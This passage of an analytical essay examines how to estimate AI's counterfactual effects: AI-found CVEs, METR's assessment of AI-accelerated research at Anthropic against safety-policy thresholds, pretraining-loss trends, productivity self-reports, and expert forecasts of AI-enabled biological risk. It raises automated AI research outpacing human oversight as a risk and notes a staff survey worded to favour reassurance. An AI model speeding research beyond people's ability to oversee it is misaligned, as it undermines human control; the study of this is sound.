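A label on a discovery records how someone made it, but the counterfactual also depends on whether and when someone else would have made it without AI. If a person would have found the same flaw three years later, AI's effect is to give developers the chance to fix it three years earlier.

When AI brings discoveries forward, later counts should fall. Suppose people find 100 flaws a year in a program, and AI finds another 100 this year. If people would have found 40 of those next year and 20 the year after, the next two counts drop to 60 and 80. The excess is then 40 over three years, although it was 100 in the first year. Hinton reports that Cisco Talos expects the current surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would fit with AI bringing discoveries forward, but it could also happen if AI had found flaws that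 people would never have noticed.

Stenberg thinks that if Anthropic had not reported its 45 findings in cURL, someone else probably would have, because many other people now have capable AI tools. etn.se's *New problem* supports him, reporting that developers may receive the same flaw several days running. So Anthropic's scanner may have added little compared with a world where other people still had AI, but that doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had AI.

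A label is more informative when many capable people have long tried and failed to get the result. In 2026, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about equations that was on Smale's 1998 list of unsolved problems. Without AI, people probably would not have found it that year. A minor bug that nobody had looked for has no such history of failed attempts.

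Labels can also hide human contributions. Cunningham and Rush have since added Anthropic's account of how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, prompted Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. They caution that such simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the result.

### What makes a trend baseline credible?

A long, stable history narrows the range of plausible forecasts. If yearly figures scatter around a straight line on the logarithmic scale with standard deviation s, the standard error for the next year is

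s × √[1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²],

where n is the number of years in the fit, t* is the year being forecast and t̄ is the average of the fitted years. Take the forecast of 133 and a scatter of about 5%. With ten years of history, the 95% interval runs from about 116 to 153, so an observed 200 is well outside it. With only three years, the interval runs from about 42 to 425, largely because three points are too few to estimate the scatter. Both intervals assume that the old trend would have continued, so they leave out the risk of a new cause.

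Forecasters who publish their prediction in advance cannot adjust the window after seeing the result. FIRST published such a forecast in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the forecast's median as 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. If CVEs keep appearing at the August rate that Greig reports, the year will end with roughly 115,000. That is nearly twice the median but just inside the interval, so the total alone is not conclusive evidence that something new happened.

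The forecast figure must also be clear. Gamblin gives FIRST's February figure as 43,757, which would have meant a fall from 2025. With the published median and the same monthly pattern, the overshoot from January to April would have been about 8% instead of 46%.

Comparison series help separate the effects of AI from changes in reporting. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks CVE counts down by reporting organisation, so researchers can exclude organisations that expanded their cataloguing. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities also help, because GitHub's backlog of old entries adds very few of them. But AI affects exploitation too, so that series can't stand in for a world without AI.

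Researchers can also test the method on periods when they know AI had no effect. They fit the line to data up to an earlier date, forecast the following years and see how large a false effect appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a related check on AI capability trends, comparing how well different curves predict data left out of the fit. Rapid7 (2018) reports that the rate of new CVE entries "exploded in 2017", long before language models could find flaws. The count jumped again by more than 6,000 in 2021, then fell slightly in 2022. A line fitted up to 2016 or 2020 would therefore have shown a large false effect. Any estimate for 2026 needs a margin of error wide enough to include jumps of that size.

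## How much of the speed-up in AI research is due to AI?

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next models. If this speeds up progress, the resulting models could speed up research further, and people might lose the ability to oversee it. Some company safety policies therefore set thresholds as multiples of a past rate of progress. One test for the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is whether a model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

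*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises Anthropic's threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, AI's automation of research must be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

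Comparing two periods can show whether Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, but attributing the doubling to AI requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would be progressing today if its researchers had no AI. METR (2026) considers it very difficult to run an accurate experiment on researchers, so most of the evidence comes from trends and economic models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

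From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. In its main finding, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it believed that help from AI was much of the reason (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

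METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to put models that have taken different tests on a single scale. For a similar index of mathematical ability, Epoch AI assumes that the chance of model i answering question j correctly is

1 / (1 + exp[−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)]).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the formula to many results gives each model a score. On the main index, Epoch AI scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. That is informative only if a point near 150 represents about as much progress as one near 130.

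Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR puts the figure at "around twice", but would not be surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3.

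METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same share and adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says they also cover the reasons for crediting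 AI with most of the continuing acceleration. Publishing everything might not settle the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### From twice the past rate to AI's own effect

Even if all these figures are right, "twice the past rate" does not mean that AI doubled the rate. Set the past rate at 1 and today's at 1.9. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, today's rate would be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18, so AI multiplies it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. More generally,

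AI's multiplier = R / [R − s(R − 1)],

where R is today's rate relative to the past and s is AI's share of the increase. The table applies this to METR's range of estimates, with AI's share at 80% and at 50%.

| Today's rate relative to the past | Rate without AI (80% share) | AI's multiplier (80% share) | AI's multiplier (50% share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest estimate) | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
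| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.08 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.18 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2.9 (highest estimate) | 1.38 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With a share of 80%, today's rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the past rate before AI itself had doubled it.

The subtraction assumes that the effects of AI and other improvements add, but they might instead multiply. For example, if other improvements alone would raise the past rate from 1 to 1.18 and AI alone would raise it to 1.61, together they would raise it to 1.9. Removing AI from today's research would then lower the rate by 0.72, which is 80% of the increase. Adding AI to past research would have raised the rate by only 0.61, or 68% of the increase. If METR's 80% describes what AI would have added to the old rate, the multiplier is about 1.7 instead of 1.6. This difference matters less than the uncertainty about the 1.9.

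The starting point matters more. Anthropic's researchers already had AI assistants in 2024 and 2025. If those assistants had raised the past rate by 10%, today's rate with no AI at all would be 1.18 / 1.1 = 1.07, and AI's full multiplier would be about 1.8. Research may also get harder as people use up the easier ideas. If the rate would have fallen to 0.9 without AI, AI more than doubled the rate and accounts for more than the whole increase.

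### One jump or a faster trend?

A single unusually good model can make a steady trend look faster. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one large model adds another 10, they rise by 25 points that year, or 1.67 times the usual amount. Anthropic's Mythos models, which belong to a larger class than its earlier ones, could have had this effect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit such a jump, but argues that those of its unreleased models do not. He says including the unreleased models' scores raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

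There could also be both a jump and a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the faster trend began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow for the time researchers need to benefit from a new model. If AI caused 80% of the increase to 1.63, its multiplier would be about 1.4. These lines pass through few points with wide error bars, so they show how much the answer depends on the assumed shape, but they can't be used to determine which shape is right.

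METR quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and by dprkay's count two of them mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Steady hiring would already be part of the past trend, so only faster hiring, or hiring better people, could explain an acceleration. Another of the 11 favoured a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

### An earlier doubling with little help from AI

Progress had sped up once before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete in about half of attempts, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and gets rewarded for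 good ones.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures. These three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth is a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

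In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist uses this history to challenge METR's explanation. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, so each company had a single speed-up of about two times. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore be the same benefit from reinforcement learning, a year later.

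This objection is serious because it gives an example of a doubling that had little to do with AI doing research. It would also make the result depend on which company's past serves as the baseline. Suppose OpenAI's scores rose by 10 points a year before its speed-up and 20 after it, while Anthropic's rose by 12 and later 24. Anthropic's new rate would be twice its old one, but only 1.2 times the rate OpenAI had already reached before Anthropic sped up. Something like this may be why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR suggests two other reasons: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

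The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation only loosely. Epoch AI's data include a Claude reasoning model from February 2025, eight months before the start of METR's faster period. But a company can release such a model long before it uses the method on a large scale. METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer the objection either, because Anthropic could have used the same total better, for instance by moving more of it to reinforcement learning. METR saw non-public data on this. It thinks other causes mattered in late 2025 and AI matters more now, which is compatible with a late benefit from reinforcement learning that AI has since helped to extend.

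### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated how much this raised a researcher's total output, using a model that some of his colleagues dispute.

He treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results:

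output = code^β × other work^(1 − β).

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs. β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at one half. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Each doubling of code raises output by only 41%.

The answer is sensitive to β. It would be 1.9 if coding had been 30% of the work and 4.3 if it had been 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

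The answer depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. Kwa tested this with a more general function, related to the one Demirer and colleagues used for software production. In the table, a low σ means other work is a bottleneck, and a high σ means extra code can largely replace that work.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in total output |
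|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column barely changes because the model must always reproduce the eightfold rise in code. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers move their time to it, so they could have produced eight times the code only with a very large speed-up per hour of coding from AI. If code easily replaces other work, they spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The stability is partly a mathematical coincidence, which holds best when code has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4.

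Kwa rules out a σ much below 0.5, because researchers would then spend almost no time coding. But this argument assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research. Kwa acknowledges that if they write more code because it has become easy or fun, the amount they write no longer indicates how valuable it is.

The GitHub data described earlier give reason to worry about this. Programmers who worked alongside AI agents had a similar rise in code but only 20% more releases, although a software release is not a research result. A commenter on Kwa's post described something similar in product development, where easier coding let people test more ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

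New code may also be worth less per line. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. Their finished changes added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise becomes a 4.4-fold rise, and the Cobb-Douglas estimate falls from 2.8 to 2.1. Kwa also considers that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for this alone gives him a range of 2.3 to 2.7, and correcting for longer code as well lowers it to between 1.8 and 2.1.

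Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level with newer models that don't seem much wordier. His case is weaker for code that people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for viewing a project's task list. If such code made the average line worth half as much as before, the eightfold increase would count as fourfold, and total output would double, since 4^0.5 = 2. For total output to rise by less than that, the average line would have to be worth even less. That seems quite possible, though Kwa thinks it unlikely, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

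His estimate also uses an earlier baseline than METR's assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, code per person was 3.2 times its late-2025 level, and the same formula implies that output was only 1.8 times its late-2025 level.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

When researchers get 2.8 times as much done, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute held fixed, 2.8 times as much labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast, and 2.1 times as much labour makes it 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require about 3.5 times as much labour.

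The range of 1.5 to 1.8 includes the 1.6 that follows from METR's estimates. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but it could easily be luck, because the baselines differ and the values of β and the exponents rest on guesses.

Cotra works in the opposite direction and gets a much larger speed-up for researchers. Growth in training compute contributes part of the progress however fast researchers work, so doubling total progress through better software alone requires software progress to more than double. Software must advance 2.5 times as fast if it normally contributes two-thirds of the total (⅓ + ⅔ × 2.5 = 2), or 3 times as fast if it contributes half. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 and assumes labour and experimental compute matter equally for software. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in software, or 4 to 9 times. Since ideas also get harder to find when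 researchers work through them faster, she suggests the true figure may be about 10.

If AI multiplies total progress by 1.6 instead of 2, the same steps give about 3.7 to 4.9 before allowing for harder ideas, still well above Kwa's 2.5. Both estimates could be right if AI also helps a lot with non-coding work, for which Kwa assumed no speed-up, or if Anthropic's newer models helped more by October than its models had in the spring. The index may instead overstate how much progress accelerated. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a 12-fold speed-up support Cotra's figure, but METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence.

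### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The index measures finished models. OpenAI has published a measure of an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

averaged over N tokens that the model did not see in training. It falls as the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. L is also called log-perplexity.

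Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. They fitted two straight lines that met in February 2026. Before that date, the loss fell by about 0.022 per year, and after it by 0.156 per year, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts this ratio at about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

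The ratio is so large partly because the old rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ratio falls below four if we instead compare the recent rate with the average from 2022 to late 2026, about 0.04 a year.

OpenAI's history also suggests a cause other than AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, close to the date of the bend, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the old rate was unusually slow, the new one is partly a catch-up that will end, and OpenAI might have seen much of the same bend without help from AI, though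 the published figures are not enough to determine how much. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and the sample of code is small.

Techkoll reports that two other measures, the Epoch index and METR's own capability index, show no break in early 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which can raise benchmark scores without much change in pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the related point about Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. Anthropic's pretraining loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's.

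The loss therefore shows almost none of the acceleration that reasoning models brought in 2024, and the capability indices show no sign of the acceleration that OpenAI reports for 2026. A company that promises to act when "progress" doubles must specify both the measure it will use and the past period it will compare against.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two"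 would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's position changed within days of that review. In early November, it had written in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

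Cotra believes that METR's findings show Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading of her two conditions, since progress is about twice as fast and AI is plausibly the main reason. But Kwa notes that Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview referred to a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace. If that means AI alone must double the rate, a multiplier of 1.6 is too low. The same estimates can therefore put Anthropic above or below the threshold, and a clearer policy would state whether the doubling refers to total progress or to AI's contribution.

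Counting expected progress can let a company act sooner. When the interval for the observed acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, a company that waited for proof of a doubling might not act until long after it had happened. However, outsiders can check a forecast from confidential data even less easily than a past trend, so they have to trust the company to announce an expected doubling.

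## Can people say what would have happened without AI?

When Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold speed-up, they are estimating how long their work would have taken without AI. Researchers rely on such judgements when they have no control group, comparison group or usable trend, and sometimes just because asking is easy. They ask workers how long their own tasks would have taken, and experts about the risk of events such as epidemics. They now also ask AI models how long a finished piece of work would have taken a person.

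### Workers' estimates of their own time

A worker who says that AI saved an hour is comparing how long the work took with AI to how long it would have taken without it, and may be wrong about either. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, checked the two separately, using 24 simple tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take. Others did the tasks after being randomly assigned to work alone or with a chatbot.

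People predicted that tasks would take 99 seconds without AI and 43 with it, but the actual averages were 94 and 86. They expected AI to save 56 seconds, and it saved fewer than 8, too little to distinguish from no saving. Their estimate of the counterfactual, the time without AI, was accurate, and nearly all the error was in their estimate of the time with AI. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average.

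Practice with AI did not help people judge its speed. In a further experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined than people who had worked alone to think it was faster. They also chose AI for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the other group.

These tasks took a minute or two, and it is much harder to imagine how a month of programming would have gone without AI. But an employer can time the work done with AI instead of asking about it, so that only the time without AI has to be estimated. Memory is a poor substitute for timing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who had been slowed down by AI still believed afterwards that it had sped them up.

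### Why time saved overstates value

Even a perfectly accurate answer about time can exaggerate what AI is worth, because people choose different tasks once they have it. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document takes her one hour and a pull request takes five. She spends four hours on each kind of work and finishes four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour. She divides her day as before and finishes four of each.

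Suppose the value of her day is √(documents × pull requests), which rewards a balance between the two. This value rises from √(4 × 0.8) = 1.79 to √(4 × 4) = 4. Her productivity gain then has three possible values.

| What is compared | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time for her old tasks, without and with AI | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| Value of a day's work, with and without AI | 4 / 1.79 | 2.24 times |
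| Time for her new tasks, without and with AI | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 times |

If somebody asks how long today's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully answer 24 hours. But without AI she would have written fewer than four pull requests instead of spending 20 hours on them, so the answer of "three times" compares her day with one that would never have happened. METR shows that the three measures always fall in this order if people divide their time to produce the most value and know how much AI speeds up each task. The order may change if they misjudge the speedup.

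The gap is widest for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the week's work. The time measure gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if nobody visits the website. Such work may be common, since staff at Anthropic reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Some of it was exploratory and may have been useful, so it would be wrong to count it either as worthless or as worth all the time it would have taken by hand.

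### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It asked about speed and value separately. On value, it asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. It also asked how many equally skilled copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

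The median answer on speed was 3 times, and the medians on value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected a gap in this direction but was surprised that it was not larger.

Answers to two of the questions differed noticeably when they should have roughly agreed. Someone who would have produced half as much value in a month without AI would have needed about two months to produce what they did in one month with it. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

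METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing the results of the early-2025 trial may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect. The sample may also be biased, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

Respondents also estimated that their gain in value a year earlier, in March 2025, was 1.3 times. This is close to the speed-up that developers in that trial wrongly believed they had. The respondents were different people doing different work, so 1.3 may be right for them. But the agreement between the two sets of self-reports is weak evidence if both groups misjudged AI's effect in the same way.

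Ordinary workers report much smaller speedups. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that people who had used generative AI in the previous week reported an average fall of 3.8% in their working time, equivalent to working 1.04 times as fast. About half reported almost no fall. Both surveys can be right, because METR recruited people who program, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. Workers can also save time on one task and spend it on another without working fewer hours.

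### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

The wording of a survey can make its answers almost useless. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

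METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that this answer could mean anything from 0% to just under 50%, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low even if all 16 people chose it. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both statements could have made people more likely to give a reassuring answer.

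Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but according to METR, Anthropic counted this as a "no" in its original report. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Anyone who misread the question and answered "unlikely" would have received no follow-up, so the procedure could only reduce the number of higher answers.

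METR still agreed that the risk was very low, both because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating research.

### AI models as judges of human time

AI models can estimate task times for far more work than any survey could cover. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task would have taken a competent professional and how long the user had spent on it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

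To check the estimates, Anthropic first reworded the question and found that Claude's answers hardly changed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so Anthropic also gave Claude 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude's estimates therefore explained about 21% of the variation in actual times, and the developers' about 45%. Claude had only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the project.

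Doubling every estimate would leave a correlation unchanged, so a correlation also can't reveal a uniform error. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate. Suppose Claude thinks a task would have taken 90 minutes without AI, and the user finished it in 18, a saving of 80%. If a person would have needed only 45 minutes, the saving is 60%. If the user then spent another 18 minutes correcting the result outside the chat, the saving drops to 20%. The check on software tasks covered only the time without AI, and Claude cannot see what users do after a conversation ends.

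Coding agents leave a fuller record. In a METR (2026) study, Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026. She counted a person as working in any ten-minute period in which they typed a message. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read shortened transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. It was told to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. Dividing GPT-5's estimate by the time each person worked gave speed-ups from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

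Deng treats these figures as a "soft upper bound" on the true gain in productivity, because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help and spend part of the day on other things. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall. Users are also often specialists, who would have finished sooner without AI than the engineer GPT-5 was asked to imagine.

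The transcripts also contain work that people would have skipped without AI. One employee reviewed eight pull requests and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 would not have existed without it. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If that work had no value, a 4x speed-up would be a gain of only 2.1x.

Deng compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 made by staff. The two typically differed by a factor of two or three, and GPT-5's were usually longer. With errors of this size, the method can distinguish a tenfold speed-up from none, but not a 1.5-fold speed-up from a twofold one. Because the staff estimates were also judgements, the comparison shows how closely GPT-5 agrees with people but can't establish whether either is right.

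The person with the largest speed-up ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Deng suggests that METR's trials may have understated AI's effect by having developers work on one task at a time. If so, transcripts could show a gain that those trials missed, though the extra tasks may be less valuable.

Epoch AI has applied a similar method to OpenAI's public Codex repository, using three models to estimate how long one engineer would have needed to reproduce each accepted change. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours by hand. Small errors in the estimates matter less in this comparison because nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day, but it would be misleading if people often submitted several days' work at once.

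### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Experts who estimate the risk of an epidemic have no direct record to check, such as a timing or a transcript. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done very well in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, accidentally or on purpose.

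The median expert put this at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the second case, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

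It is tempting to read 0.3% as the risk without AI, but it is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, including whatever they expected AI to contribute. For any one forecaster,

overall risk = q × risk with the capability + (1 − q) × risk without it,

where q is the chance that AI has the capability. Someone who gives 0.3% overall, 1.5% with the capability and a q of 10% must believe that the risk without it is about 0.17%. The capability would then multiply the risk by nine, not five.

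The increase also may not be due entirely to that one capability. If AI matches top virologists on a test, it has probably improved at other things too, and the forecasters may have had those in mind. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to ask forecasters about two worlds that differ only in this capability.

Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different panel, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Perhaps the new panel did not know about o3's result, or thought the test mattered less in practice than the first panel had assumed. Either way, the 1.5% is a poor guide to what experts believe once AI matches the virologists.

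### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

The later panel also forecast the results of the Active Site trial before they were known, which gave a rare chance to check such judgements against an experiment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete the three core tasks.

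| | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The superforecasters predicted both success rates most accurately and the virologists least accurately, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. But the virologists expected the smallest relative gain from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated when they pooled all the tasks. A group can therefore be badly wrong about the baseline and still estimate the relative gain reasonably well. This ranking may not hold in another trial, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

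The trial was small. Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 15%, so the median forecast of 12% for that group could have been nearly right. In the AI group, four of 77 succeeded, which is consistent with a rate of about 1% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high.

When the forecasters learned the results, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had said they would raise their estimates, to a median of 0.7%, if a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double their estimate of the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many other things.

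### How to get better estimates

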